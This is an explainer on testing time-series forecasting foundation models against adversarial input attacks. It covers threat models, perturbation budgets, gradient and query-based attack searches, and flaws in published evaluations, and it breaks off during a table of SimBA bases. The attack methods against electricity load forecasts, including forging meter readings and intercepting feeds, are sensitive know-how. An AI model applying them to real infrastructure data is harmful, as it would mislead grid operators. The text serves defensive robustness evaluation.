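# Testing the adversarial robustness of time-series foundation models across domains

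## What time-series foundation models are and what robustness means for them

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, usually at equal intervals, such as an electricity grid's hourly load, a shop's daily sales or a country's monthly births. Forecasters use past values to estimate the next ones. *Chronos-2* (Guerron, 2026) describes two older ways to do this. A forecaster can fit a separate statistical model, such as ARIMA or exponential smoothing, to each series, or train one neural network on a whole dataset of related series. A time-series foundation model (TSFM) is meant to make both unnecessary. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) defines a TSFM as a large model pretrained on a massive and varied collection of series so that it can forecast series that were not in its training data without retraining. Most TSFMs have tens or hundreds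 of millions of parameters, far fewer than the big language models.

A time-series foundation model is robust if its forecasts stay good when something corrupts or changes its input. The input matters because the model's weights stay fixed during use, so its only information about the series it is forecasting is the window of past values it receives.

### From readings to a forecast

Suppose a grid operator has the hourly load for the last 128 hours and wants the next 48. The 128 readings are the context window, of length L = 128, and the 48 hours are the forecast horizon, H. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready*, the first systematic study of attacks on these models, used the same two lengths for short-term forecasts of hourly load. The model is a function from the first stretch to the second:

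$$f: (x_1, \dots, x_L) \mapsto (\hat{x}_{L+1}, \dots, \hat{x}_{L+H})$$

*A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2023) introduced TimesFM, a Google model that computes this function in a few steps. It first scales the readings using the mean and standard deviation of the first 32. If those 32 average 400 megawatts with a standard deviation of 50, a reading of 450 becomes 1.0. It then cuts the 128 scaled readings into four patches of 32, and a small network turns each patch into a vector, or token. The tokens pass through a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. An output layer then uses the last token to produce the next 128 values at once. Reversing the scaling turns an output of 0.6 into 430 megawatts, and the operator keeps the first 48 values.

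Longer horizons require more passes. TimesFM needs six passes to forecast 720 hours. After each pass, it appends the 128 new forecasts to the context, so from the second pass on it processes its earlier forecasts as if they were observed data.

This version of TimesFM returns a point forecast, which is one number for each hour. Other models return a probabilistic forecast, which gives a distribution for each hour as quantiles or many sampled futures. An operator deciding how much reserve capacity to hold needs the upper part of that distribution more than the middle.

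### Why one model serves many domains

Zero-shot use means applying the model to a new series without changing the released weights. It can work across domains because scaling removes the units. Megawatts and births become numbers of similar size, leaving only the shape of each series, such as its trends, daily and weekly cycles, and sudden steps. Das and colleagues pretrained TimesFM mostly on Wikipedia page views, and added Google search interest, several public datasets and three million synthetic series. One of the public datasets contains hourly electricity load, so the operator's series would resemble some of the pretraining data.

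Zero-shot forecasting has performed respectably but unevenly. In *Foundation or Formula*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, so no model could have seen them before, and compared the newest TimesFM with classical methods over 12 steps. TimesFM's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in every scenario, while each classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best in at least one. But automatic ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM on seasonal data that suited ARIMA and contained at least four cycles. The other four foundation models in the study did not stay as close to the best method across all scenarios, and neither did TimesFM at steps 25 to 48. The main reasons to use one model everywhere are therefore convenience and avoiding very large errors. Doing so also creates a security risk, since any weakness in a set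 of released weights is present wherever somebody runs them.

### Attack, accident and real change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly in order to change the output a great deal. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues it is

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \delta$$

where δ is a list of L small changes, one for each reading (many of them may be zero), and a perturbation budget limits how large they may be. In the operator's case δ could be the work of an intruder who sits between the meters and the forecasting service and shifts some readings by a few megawatts.

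How well the intruder can choose δ depends on what he knows about the model. In a white-box attack, he has the model's weights and can compute the gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a small change in each reading. In a black-box attack, he can only submit inputs and see the resulting forecasts. White-box attacks are realistic for models with public weights, because anyone can download them.

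Robustness to deliberate change is a worst-case property, measured by how bad the forecast gets under the most harmful δ within the budget. For accidental corruption, such as a stuck meter, a lost hour of data or electrical noise, the natural measure is the average forecast error over many likely faults. A good average is weak evidence about the worst case, because random errors in 128 readings will seldom line up in the most damaging pattern.

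When the data distribution changes, the readings are still correct, so the forecast should respond. This happens when a factory closes and the load drops for good, or when the operator moves the model from electricity to hospital admissions. Ebrahim and colleagues included such a case in one of their nine processes, where the level of the series jumps by ten times the standard deviation of the noise, 70% of the way through the context, and a good method forecasts from the new level. A model that ignored every sudden jump would withstand forged readings but fail this test. A model may be unable to distinguish a forged drop from a real one using the numbers alone, so the test's designers have to decide beforehand which changes the forecast should follow.

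### Design differences that matter for testing

Zhang and colleagues attacked six models. Differences in the models' designs affect how one can attack them and what an attack can damage. The table describes the versions the researchers tested.

| Model | Network | One token holds | Decoding | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | decoder-only | a patch of continuous values | step by step, in blocks | point |
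| Time-MoE | decoder-only, mixture of experts | one continuous value | step by step | point |
| UniTS | encoder-only | a patch of continuous values | parallel | point |
| Moirai | encoder-only | a patch of continuous values | parallel | distribution |
| Chronos | encoder-decoder | one binned value | step by step | distribution |
| TabPFN-TS | encoder-only | one binned value | parallel | distribution |

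A decoder-only network, such as TimesFM, predicts each part of a series from the parts before it. An encoder-only network lets every position use information from every other position, and it fills in placeholders for the whole forecast horizon at once. An encoder-decoder uses one network to process the past and another to generate the forecast. A mixture of experts sends each token through a few specialised sub-networks instead of the entire model.

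Zhang and colleagues call Chronos, an Amazon model, decoder-only in their text but encoder-decoder in their table. The table is right, since Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024), in *Chronos*, built the model mainly on T5, an encoder-decoder language model. They ran a single experiment with the decoder-only GPT-2 to show that the method extends to it. For Time-MoE, *UniCA* (2025) gives the same decoder-only design with one token for each time point, and Laglil and colleagues confirm the parallel, masked-encoder design of Moirai. The rows for UniTS and TabPFN-TS rely only on Zhang and colleagues.

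Of these traits, the binning in Chronos matters most to a tester. Chronos divides each reading by the mean absolute value of the context, then replaces the result with the number of the bin it falls into. If that mean is 400 megawatts, a reading of 450 becomes 1.125 and shares a bin with nearby values. A change too small to move a reading into another bin affects the model only by slightly shifting the mean, and with it the scale of all 128 readings. The binning function is flat between bin edges, so its gradient there is zero and gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran only black-box attacks on Chronos and TabPFN-TS. They describe both the input and the output of TabPFN-TS as binned, but binned output alone would not block a gradient-based attack, because the bin probabilities still vary smoothly with the input. Anyone testing that model should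 check its code to confirm that the input is binned.

Chronos cannot forecast a value beyond its outermost bin centres, which Ansari and colleagues note as a limitation for series with a strong trend. The bins also limit how far an attack can push the forecast, though this limit changes with the scale.

When a model decodes step by step, errors caused by an attack can compound, because the model uses its early forecasts as input for later ones. The effect depends on the forecast horizon. For the operator's 48-hour horizon, TimesFM needs only one pass, so there is no feedback, whereas Chronos samples 48 values in sequence, each conditioned on the earlier ones. Parallel decoders don't feed forecasts back as input.

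How a forecast can fail depends on the type of output. A point forecast can only be wrong in value, but a forecast distribution can also become too narrow while its median stays the same, leaving the operator with too little reserve and no visible sign of trouble. Chronos also samples possible futures at random, so two runs on the same input differ, and a tester needs enough samples to distinguish that variation from the effect of an attack.

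Three of the six families have since changed on these points. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (Yu, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) lists the releases of Moirai 2.0 in August 2025, TimesFM 2.5 in September and Chronos-2 in October. Chronos-2 is still the current Chronos. Its model card, *Chronos-2* (updated June 2026), describes an encoder-only network of 120 million parameters. It works on patches and returns quantiles for many steps at once, so it no longer has the binned input that blocked gradient attacks on the first Chronos. TimesFM 2.5 still decodes in blocks but now returns quantiles. Moirai 2.0 replaced its parallel encoder with a step-by-step decoder, the reverse of the change in Chronos. Yu and colleagues give its size as 11.4 million parameters, but Laglil and colleagues give 36 million.

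Jain and Sen (2026) announced the newest model, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026 in *TimesFM-3*. It has 330 million parameters, forecasts several related series together, and produces the whole horizon in one pass, with nine quantiles for each step. Jain and Sen list compounding errors among the drawbacks of the older block-by-block method. The weights have a non-commercial licence, according to Google Research's model card, *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, so TimesFM 2.5 is likely to stay in business use for some time. An attack result for "TimesFM" or "Chronos" therefore means little without the version number.

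### Three kinds of transfer

Transfer can mean three things in this field. One is accuracy transfer, in which a model's low error carries over to a new domain. This is not automatic. *A Survey on Time-Series Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a classifier on each dataset in a large archive and then trained it further on each of the others. The initial training helped in some pairs and harmed in others, and it was more likely to help when the two datasets were similar. TSFMs can still work well on data quite unlike the usual pretraining series. Yu and colleagues applied them to counts of how often one business activity directly follows another, and the TSFMs generally made smaller errors than models trained from scratch on the same data.

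Attack transfer occurs when an input altered to fool one model also fools another. An attacker who cannot see inside a commercial forecasting service might craft δ on an open model and send the altered input to the service, which would give him some of the power of a white-box attack without access to the service's internals. Robustness transfer occurs when a defence developed in one domain also works in another, for example if a model hardened on electricity data also withstands attacks on traffic data.

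Success in one of the three is not evidence of success in the others. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, TimesFM was among the most accurate models on clean data, but their gradient attack reduced its accuracy more than that of any other model.

### Two measures of error

All such comparisons need a measure of forecast error that works across domains. The normalised mean absolute error (NMAE) divides the total absolute error by the total size of the true values:

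$$\text{NMAE} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{H} |x_t - \hat{x}_t|}{\sum_{t=1}^{H} |x_t|}$$

where t now counts the steps of the horizon. Suppose the true load over four hours is 400, 500, 600 and 500 megawatts and the forecast is 420, 480, 570 and 510. The errors are 20, 20, 30 and 10, which add up to 80; the loads add up to 2,000; the NMAE is 0.04. If an altered context pushes every forecast to 60 megawatts above the truth, the errors add up to 240 and the NMAE rises to 0.12.

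NMAE has no units, so forecast errors for electricity can be compared with those for births. But it depends on where the scale's zero lies, so the same temperature forecast has a far smaller NMAE in kelvin than in degrees Celsius. NMAE is undefined for a solar plant at night, because all the values in the denominator are zero.

NMAE judges a single number for each hour. For a distribution the usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

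$$\text{CRPS}(F, x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left( F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{x \le z\} \right)^2 dz$$

F(z) is the probability that the forecast gives to a value of z or less, and the second term jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value x. The score is the area under the squared gap between the two curves, and lower is better. If the forecast gives 480 and 520 megawatts a probability of one half each and the truth is 500, the gap is one half from 480 to 520, and the score is 0.25 × 40 = 10 megawatts. A point forecast of 480 would have scored 20, because the CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error. The CRPS therefore puts point and distribution models on the same scale.

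Zhang and colleagues estimate F from 100 samples. Models that return quantiles need a slightly different score, the pinball loss. For a forecast q of the τ-quantile, this loss is the larger of τ(x − q) and (1 − τ)(q − x). Its average over all levels τ, doubled, equals the CRPS, which Ebrahim and colleagues approximate by averaging over nine deciles. TimesFM-3 gives no quantile below the 10th percentile or above the 90th, so neither score can measure how an attack changes its forecast of extreme loads.

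## Which changes to the input a test should allow

A worst-case test needs limits, because an attacker who could rewrite the whole context window could get almost any forecast he wanted. Security researchers call these limits a threat model. Zhang and colleagues define theirs by the attacker's goal, his knowledge of the model, and how much of the input he may change. A model can pass under one threat model and fail under another, so a robustness score means little unless the tester reports all three parts of the threat model.

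### What the attacker wants the forecast to do

An attacker may simply want the forecast to be wrong, or he may want a particular wrong forecast. Zhang and colleagues write both as the same search:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in S} \; \sigma \cdot \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

S is the set of permitted changes, and 𝓛 is the distance between the forecast and a reference sequence y. The sign σ is +1 in an untargeted attack, where the search moves the forecast away from y, and −1 in a targeted attack, where the search moves it towards y.

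For an untargeted attack, Zhang and colleagues use the model's own clean forecast as the reference instead of the true future, because an intruder in the grid operator's feed doesn't know the next 48 hours of load. This keeps the attack realistic but makes it somewhat weaker, because pushing the output away from a clean forecast that was already wrong can bring it closer to the truth.

For a targeted attack they build y by transforming the clean forecast:

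$$y_\tau = a \cdot \hat{x}_\tau + c(\tau)$$

The factor a stretches or flips the forecast, and c(τ) adds an amount that can differ from step to step. Suppose the clean forecast for four hours is 420, 480, 570 and 510 megawatts, and the readings in the context have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. The table applies the formula once to the values in megawatts and once to standardised values (the value minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation), with the standardised results converted back to megawatts.

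| Target | Setting | Formula applied to megawatts | Formula applied to standardised values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | a = 0.5, c = 0 | 210, 240, 285, 255 | 410, 440, 485, 455 |
| Flipping | a = −1, c = 0 | −420, −480, −570, −510 | 380, 320, 230, 290 |
| Drift | a = 1, c grows by 10 MW an hour | 430, 500, 600, 550 | 430, 500, 600, 550 |
| Local offset | a = 1, c = 60 MW in hour 3 only | 420, 480, 630, 510 | 420, 480, 630, 510 |

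Targets should be functions of standardised values. Flipping the sign of a load forecast in megawatts would give a negative load. Flipping the standardised forecast instead turns a rise above the average into an equal fall below it, which an attacker might want and an operator might believe.

How far a drift target moves the forecast also depends on the choice of units. Zhang and colleagues tested drifts of 0.05 and 0.1 per step. A drift of 0.1 standard deviations per step adds up to 4.8 standard deviations, or 240 megawatts, by hour 48. A drift of 0.1 megawatts per step adds up to only 4.8 megawatts, which no operator would notice. Their other targets used a = −1, 0.5 and 2, and offsets covering the first or last quarter or half of the horizon.

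### Who could alter the readings

*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets out a threat model for electricity forecasting. An attacker at a smart meter forges that meter's readings to push the demand forecast outside the operator's tolerance. An attacker targeting a local control centre alters the wider set of measurements that arrives there, and may use smaller changes or a slow drift to avoid detection. Both attackers control only some of the meters or channels, and neither controls the forecasting software. They can query the forecaster but can't see its weights, and they know how the defence works but not its exact settings.

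The query-only assumption understates what an attacker can do to TimesFM, one of the models Shi and colleagues defend. They require the operator to leave its weights as released, and those weights are public, so a tester should assume white-box access. A black-box test makes sense for a closed commercial service such as TimeGPT, which they also include.

Access to the weights doesn't give access to the readings. The attacker's position decides which values he can change, and in which direction.

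| Position | Readings he can change | What the test should add |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised meter | That meter's readings, from the break-in onwards | A cap at the meter's share of the total |
| Intercepted feed | Every reading that passes along the link | One value per reading, if the service stores what it receives |
| Manipulated public source, such as page views | New counts only | Increases only, since he can add visits but can't remove other people's |

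The meter's share of the total can tightly limit an attack. Suppose a factory draws 8 of the operator's 400 megawatts. An intruder who makes the factory's meter report zero lowers the total by 8 megawatts, or 0.16 standard deviations, and no method of choosing δ will lower it further. The intruder can raise the total by more than that, unless the operator checks readings against the capacity of the connection.

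An interceptor can do much more, particularly if the client sends the whole context window with every request. He can then alter all 128 readings, including old ones. Zhang and colleagues consider this kind of man-in-the-middle attack. They also mention poisoned data as a danger, but their experiments keep the weights fixed and change only the input to a forecast.

### How many readings may change, and by how much

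The limit in Zhang and colleagues has two parts, which must hold together:

$$S = \left\{ \delta : \|\delta\|_0 \le rL, \;\; \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \right\}$$

The first expression counts the readings that change, and the second is the size of the largest change. With L = 128 and r = 0.25, the attacker may alter up to 32 readings, each by at most ε. Both limits are needed, because a limit on the count alone would let the attacker change a reading by any amount, and a limit on size alone would let the attacker change every reading. Limiting the Euclidean length of δ would not replace them, because the attacker could still make fewer, larger changes or more, smaller ones. For example, 128 changes of 5 megawatts have the same Euclidean length as a single change of about 57 megawatts.

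When r is below 1, the tester must choose which readings to change. Searching for the worst combination takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues change the last rL readings by default, having found that recent values tend to be the most sensitive. This default suits an intruder who broke in recently and can't reach older data. For an intruder who can choose which readings to change, the result is a lower bound on the possible effect.

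For TimesFM, the default leaves out a promising attack, which is to change the readings the model uses for scaling. The version under test scales the whole context by its first 32 readings, so a forged value among them changes the scaling of everything after it. At r = 0.75 the attack covers only readings 33 to 128, and the test reaches the first 32 only at r = 1. A tester who knows how a model scales its input should add a run that changes the readings used for scaling.

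The two limits also assume a single series. TimesFM-3 forecasts several related series together, and the energy attacker described by Shi and colleagues controls only some of the channels. The budget for such a model therefore needs a third limit, on the share of channels the attacker may change.

### The unit of the budget

A change of 10 megawatts is large for a village and negligible for a country, so ε has to adapt to the series. Zhang and colleagues multiply it by the variance of the input:

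$$\varepsilon^* = \varepsilon \cdot \text{var}(x)$$

Because the variance is the square of the standard deviation, this rule allows larger changes, relative to the standard deviation, in series with larger standard deviations. With ε = 0.25, a series with a standard deviation of 10 has a variance of 100, so each reading may change by up to 25, or 2.5 standard deviations. A series with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a variance of 0.01, so each reading may change by up to 0.0025, or 0.025 standard deviations, a hundredth of the relative change allowed in the first series.

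The size of the change the rule allows also depends on the unit. In megawatts, the operator's load has a standard deviation of 50, so the rule allows changes of 625 megawatts, more than the average load. In gigawatts, the same load has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the rule allows changes of 0.000625 gigawatts, or 0.625 megawatts.

The problem disappears if each window is standardised before the attack, because its variance is then 1. The paper doesn't make clear whether Zhang and colleagues did this. Its diagram of the protocol places the changes on the raw inputs, but the settings of the search suggest otherwise. They use projected gradient descent, which changes the readings in the direction that raises the error and brings them back within the budget whenever they exceed it. The search takes 300 steps of 0.05 each, so on raw megawatts it could move a reading by at most 15, and raising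 the limit from 625 would make no difference. On standardised values, it could cover every budget up to ε = 1. Larger budgets did produce more damage in their experiments, so they probably standardised the data.

Models can safely be compared on one dataset whether the attack ran on raw or standardised values, because they all face the same limit. Comparing domains is not safe, because if the attack ran on raw values, a difference between electricity and births could come from the units. Even if each dataset was standardised as a whole, a calm window with a standard deviation of 0.5 would get twice the limit it should. Anyone who reuses the protocol can avoid the problem by multiplying ε by each window's standard deviation, which leaves the limit unchanged on a standardised window and corrects it on any other.

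### Whether these changes are small

Zhang and colleagues call their perturbations "minimal" and "subtle", but their main results average over ε = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and over the same four values of r. If the operator's load follows a smooth daily wave with a mean of 400 megawatts and a standard deviation of 50, it peaks at 471 and falls to 329. If ε counts standard deviations, which is the more charitable reading, an attacker at ε = 1 and r = 1 may lower the peak to 421 and raise the trough to 379, which removes 71% of the daily swing. Anyone who looked at a plot of the load would notice the change.

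At ε = 0.25 the largest change is 12.5 megawatts, about 3% of the average load, and the attacker can remove at most 18% of the swing. It is fair to call that small, but not the changes in the upper half of the range. Some attacks Zhang and colleagues plot go up to ε = 5, or 250 megawatts on this load.

Shi and colleagues also use the word "small" loosely. They describe DGA, an earlier query-only attack, as working through small perturbations. In their own experiments, they measured its changes to the inputs by dividing the sum of the squared changes by the sum of the squared deviations of the clean series from its mean, so a value of 1 means that the changes are as large as the series' own variation. The values on two of their three energy datasets were 2.42 and 2.52, which correspond to a typical change of about 1.6 standard deviations. The value on the third was over 500,000, probably because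 some windows were almost constant, which made the divisor nearly zero. The same effect may have inflated the other two values.

A test should report the size of its changes both in standard deviations and in the series' units, along with the instrument's normal error. An operator can judge "12.5 megawatts, on a meter accurate to within 4 megawatts" far more easily than "ε = 0.25". Reporting results separately for each budget also helps, because an average over 16 settings doesn't show whether the mild ones caused the damage.

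### One change for each reading

The limits so far apply to one window at a time, but a forecasting service runs repeatedly on a moving window. If the operator makes a new forecast every hour from the last 128 readings, Monday's 6 pm reading appears in 128 successive inputs, over more than five days. An attack that treats each input separately may add 12 megawatts to that reading for one forecast and subtract 12 from it for the next. Nobody can do this by tampering with a meter, because the meter sends each reading only once. An attacker who intercepts complete windows could do it, but the service could detect the changes by comparing each window with the previous one.

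Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, make consistency part of the budget. A reading at position l + 1 in window n is at position l in window n + 1, and the change must be the same in both:

$$\delta_{n,\,l+1} = \delta_{n+1,\,l} = p_{n+l}, \qquad |p_t| \le \varepsilon\,|v_t|$$

Here v_t is the reading at time t and p_t is the single change to it, limited to 10% of the reading in the main experiments. To find p_t, the attack computes the gradient in every window that contains the reading, adds the gradients, and moves the reading by 1% in the direction of the sum. It repeats this ten times, carrying over part of the direction from earlier rounds.

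Su and colleagues tested the new attack on four forecasters of different designs and three datasets, covering measurements from electricity transformers, electricity consumption, and road occupancy. The models read 96 values and predicted 96. For comparison, the researchers also ran eight existing attacks, which they made consistent by picking one of the conflicting changes at random for each reading. With full access to the model, the new attack raised the mean squared error (MSE) by an average of 10.9%, 25.7% and 9.5% on the three datasets. The best existing attack raised it by 6.4%, 8.4% and 3.1%.

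The consistency constraint weakens attacks most clearly on the road data, where Su and colleagues also attacked one model, TimesNet, without it. Projected gradient descent raised the model's MSE by 59.6% when it could change each window separately, but by only 2.8% under the constraint. For the strongest unconstrained attack, the increase fell from 105.3% to 1.2%. These drops exaggerate the protection, because random picking is a crude way to adapt an attack to the constraint. The attack designed for the constraint raised MSE by 15.5%, about a seventh of the unconstrained maximum, and a better search might raise it further. Even so, most of the added error in the unconstrained test came from changes that nobody could make at a meter.

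This attacker is unrealistically strong in one respect. To choose the change at time t, the search uses every window that contains the reading, along with the true values each window should predict, which extend up to 191 steps past t. Someone forging a live feed would not have this information. The results apply to an attacker who edits a stored history afterwards, and a live attacker would probably do less harm. The four models were also trained on this dataset. The results therefore show how much the constraint can matter, but they don't show how much of the damage to a pretrained model would remain under the constraint.

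The change that the 10% limit allows depends on where zero is. Suppose a load series has a mean of 400 megawatts and a standard deviation of 50. On the raw values, a reading of 450 megawatts may change by 45. On standardised values, the same reading is 1.0 and may change by only 0.1, or 5 megawatts, while a reading of exactly 400 may not change at all. Su and colleagues probably applied the limit to standardised values, because the clean errors they report for the transformer data are typical of standardised series. The consistency rule doesn't depend on this choice, and a tester can combine it with a limit in standard deviations.

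### Smooth and jagged changes

Limits on size treat a jagged change and a smooth one alike, although an engineer looking at a plot would not. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, try to make the altered series look natural by working on its frequencies. They start from an attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for images, which directly minimises the size of the change plus the distance between the output and the target. They then add a second loss, based on the Fourier transform 𝓕, which splits a series into waves of different speeds and gives the strength of each:

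$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \big|\mathcal{F}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{F}(x)\big| + \big|\mathcal{F}(f(x+\delta)) - \mathcal{F}(y)\big|$$

The first term keeps the waves in the input close to those in the original input, and the second brings the waves in the forecast close to those in the target. (One equation in the paper uses the clean forecast instead of the target, but the step-by-step algorithm uses the target, which fits the purpose.) A weight α between 0 and 1 mixes this loss with the ordinary loss, and after each step the attack clips the changes to ε = 0.25 on normalised values.

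The frequency loss discourages isolated spikes but does not forbid them, and it does not consistently favour smoother changes. In a window of 128 readings, a single spike of 40 megawatts has the same sum of squares as a regular wave of 5 megawatts running through all of them. The spike contains every frequency, so its first term is eight times as large, leaving aside the normalisation that Feng and colleagues apply to the frequencies. But the loss penalises a wave that repeats every three hours as much as one that repeats every two days, and only the second would look smooth to an operator.

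Feng and colleagues attacked two forecasters trained on each of six datasets. On weather data, the mean absolute distance between the forecast of PatchTST, a transformer model, and the attacker's target was 0.216 before any attack. Projected gradient descent reduced it to 0.125, the adapted image attack to 0.093, and Fre-CW, the version with the frequency loss, to 0.086. Fre-CW also increased forecast error more in untargeted attacks. On one set of hourly data from electrical transformers, it raised the model's mean absolute error from 0.336 to 0.552, while projected gradient descent raised it to 0.514. The claim that Fre-CW is stealthier rests on one plotted sequence, in which its altered input has fewer small spikes. Feng and colleagues did not test whether a person or a detector would miss the alteration.

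Their target is the true future plus 10% of its absolute value, so the attacker has to know the future already. An attack that hit this target exactly would also leave an NMAE of only 0.1 on the normalised values, which is probably better than the clean forecast. The experiment therefore measures how well an attacker can steer the forecast, but gives little evidence of how much harm an attacker can do. A tester can avoid both problems by building targets from the model's own forecast.

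A test that needs smooth changes should enforce smoothness with a hard limit. One option is to build δ only from slow waves, as one variant of Zhang and colleagues' query-based attack does by keeping only the lowest frequencies. Another is to cap how much δ can change from one hour to the next, at 2 megawatts, say. Neither limit would stop the slow drift that Shi and colleagues expect from an attacker at a control centre. Adding 12 megawatts to every reading is perfectly smooth, so a tester who wants to limit it needs a separate bound on the average of δ.

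## How the worst input is searched for, and how the search can mislead

A perturbation budget allows far more changes than anyone can try. Even if each of 128 readings could only rise or fall by exactly ε, there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations. A robustness score therefore depends on the search as well as the model, and a weak search makes a fragile model look robust.

### Why random noise misses the worst case

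Consider a forecaster that predicts the next value as the plain average of the last 128. If every reading changes by ε, up or down at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the forecast typically moves by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{128}} \approx 0.09\,\varepsilon$$

If all 128 changes have the same sign, none cancel and the forecast moves by ε, about 11 times as much as random changes typically move it. For the grid operator's load, with ε set to 12.5 megawatts, random changes typically move the forecast by 1.1 megawatts, and the worst choice moves it by 12.5.

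Running more noise tests hardly helps, because fewer than one in 70 million random choices of signs move the forecast by at least half as much as the worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) make a similar calculation in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences that draws mostly on image classifiers. They point out that a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion.

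The size of the gap depends on how the forecaster weights its inputs. If reading i has weight wᵢ, then

$$\text{typical change} = \varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}, \qquad \text{worst change} = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

The two are equal for a forecaster that repeats the last reading. For one that weights every reading equally, the ratio is √L, or about 23 for a context of 512. Most neural forecasters respond to very small changes roughly as a linear forecaster would, with the gradient in place of the weights.

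### Following the gradient

The worst change to a linear forecaster's input adds ε to every reading with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every reading with a negative one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this rule to a neural network. It computes the gradient once and moves each reading by ε in the direction that raises the error. In a transformer, the gradient changes as the readings change, so one large step can miss the worst input. Carlini and colleagues warn against using FGSM as the only attack.

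Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. The version that Zhang and colleagues used is

$$\delta^{k+1} = \Pi_S\big(\delta^k + \alpha \cdot \text{sgn}(\nabla_\delta\, g(\delta^k))\big)$$

where g is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, α is the step size and Π projects the result back into the permitted set S. Each round works as follows:

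1. Run the model on the altered readings and compute g.
2. Compute how g would respond to a small change in each reading.
3. Move each reading by α in the direction that raises g.
4. Cut any change larger than ε back to ε, and undo changes to readings outside the attacker's reach.

Zhang and colleagues ran 300 rounds with a step size of α = 0.05. At ε = 0.25, a reading can reach its limit in five rounds, and the remaining rounds let it turn back if the gradient changes sign. Using only the gradient's sign suits a limit set separately for each reading, because every reading may change by up to ε, however weakly the forecast responds to it. But a fixed step can move the readings back and forth across a peak, so a tester should keep the most harmful change found, which may not be the last.

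These methods come from image research, and researchers have extended them to time-series classification and to forecasting on graphs, according to Shi and colleagues. *GENADA* (2026), which proposes a faster way to generate attacks on time series, still lists FGSM, its iterative version and PGD as the standard gradient baselines.

### A search that never leaves its starting point

In an untargeted attack, Zhang and colleagues push the forecast away from the model's own clean forecast. A search that starts from the unaltered readings can get stuck there, because the forecast equals the reference and the distance between them is zero, its minimum. For the averaging forecaster, if the changes to the readings average m, the squared error is m² and its slope with respect to each reading is 2m/128. At the start m is zero, so every slope is zero. PGD steps by the sign of the slope, which is also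 zero, so it stays where it is for all 300 rounds. Absolute error has the same problem, because common software assigns a slope of zero to its kink at zero.

A random start solves the problem. If the first random changes average +1 megawatt, every slope is positive and PGD raises all the readings to their upper limit; if they average −1, it lowers them all to their lower limit. Both directions do equal damage to the averaging forecaster, but in a neural network one may do much more damage than the other, so the search needs several starts. Carlini and colleagues report that earlier work found at least ten starts effective.

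A tester can also run one search that raises the sum of the forecasts and another that lowers it, since these objectives generally have a nonzero gradient even at the unaltered input. Targeted attacks avoid starting at a zero gradient because the forecast from the unaltered input differs from the target.

Zhang and colleagues don't state where their PGD search starts. The search severely damaged TimesFM's forecasts, so it must have moved away from its starting point in that case. But if someone rebuilds the procedure from the published steps and starts at zero perturbation, the search could stay there and give any deterministic model a perfect robustness score.

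### Searching with queries alone

An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by submitting slightly different inputs. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) nudges one reading up and down by a small amount μ and compares the results:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \delta_i} \approx \frac{g(\delta + \mu u_i) - g(\delta - \mu u_i)}{2\mu}$$

where uᵢ is a change of 1 to reading i alone. Once the search has an estimate for every reading, it updates them as PGD does.

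For a window of 128 readings, a two-sided gradient estimate takes 256 queries, two per reading. Zhang and colleagues allowed 500 queries, which is enough for only one such estimate and therefore one update. With a step size of 0.05, that update moves each reading by at most 0.05, well short of the smallest perturbation budget of 0.25. The one-sided formula in their main text compares every nudged input with the same baseline, so each estimate takes 129 queries. That allows three updates, which can move each reading by at most 0.15, still less than 0.25. Matching PGD's 300 rounds with the two-sided formula would take 76,800 queries per window. Carlini and colleagues say that black-box attacks can need more than 100,000.

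Zhang and colleagues ranked ZOO the weakest of their attacks in a comparison where every reading could change by 0.5. The query limit alone could explain that result, so a low ZOO score is poor evidence that a model is robust.

The one-sided formula has another flaw when the search starts at zero. Any change increases the distance from the clean forecast, so every slope is positive or zero, and the first update mostly raises the readings. This happens to be ideal against the averaging forecaster, but it may have little effect on a model that responds to differences between readings.

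The simple black-box attack (SimBA) doesn't estimate a gradient. It draws a direction q from a fixed set, tries a step along it, and keeps the step only if it helps:

$$\delta^{k+1} = \begin{cases} \delta^k + \alpha q & \text{if } g(\delta^k + \alpha q) > g(\delta^k) \\ \delta^k - \alpha q & \text{otherwise, if } g(\delta^k - \alpha q) > g(\delta^k) \\ \delta^k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The search uses one or two queries per direction and doesn't reuse directions. Zhang and colleagues compared three sets of directions, or bases. In each basis, the squares of the changes in any one direction add up to 1.

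| Basis | What one direction changes | Example with 128 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Point | A single reading | One reading by 1 |
| Cosine | The whole context, in a regular wave | Every reading by at most 0.125 |
| Wavelet | A stretch of readings, with one half up and the other half down | 16 readings by +0.18 and the next 16 by −0.18 |

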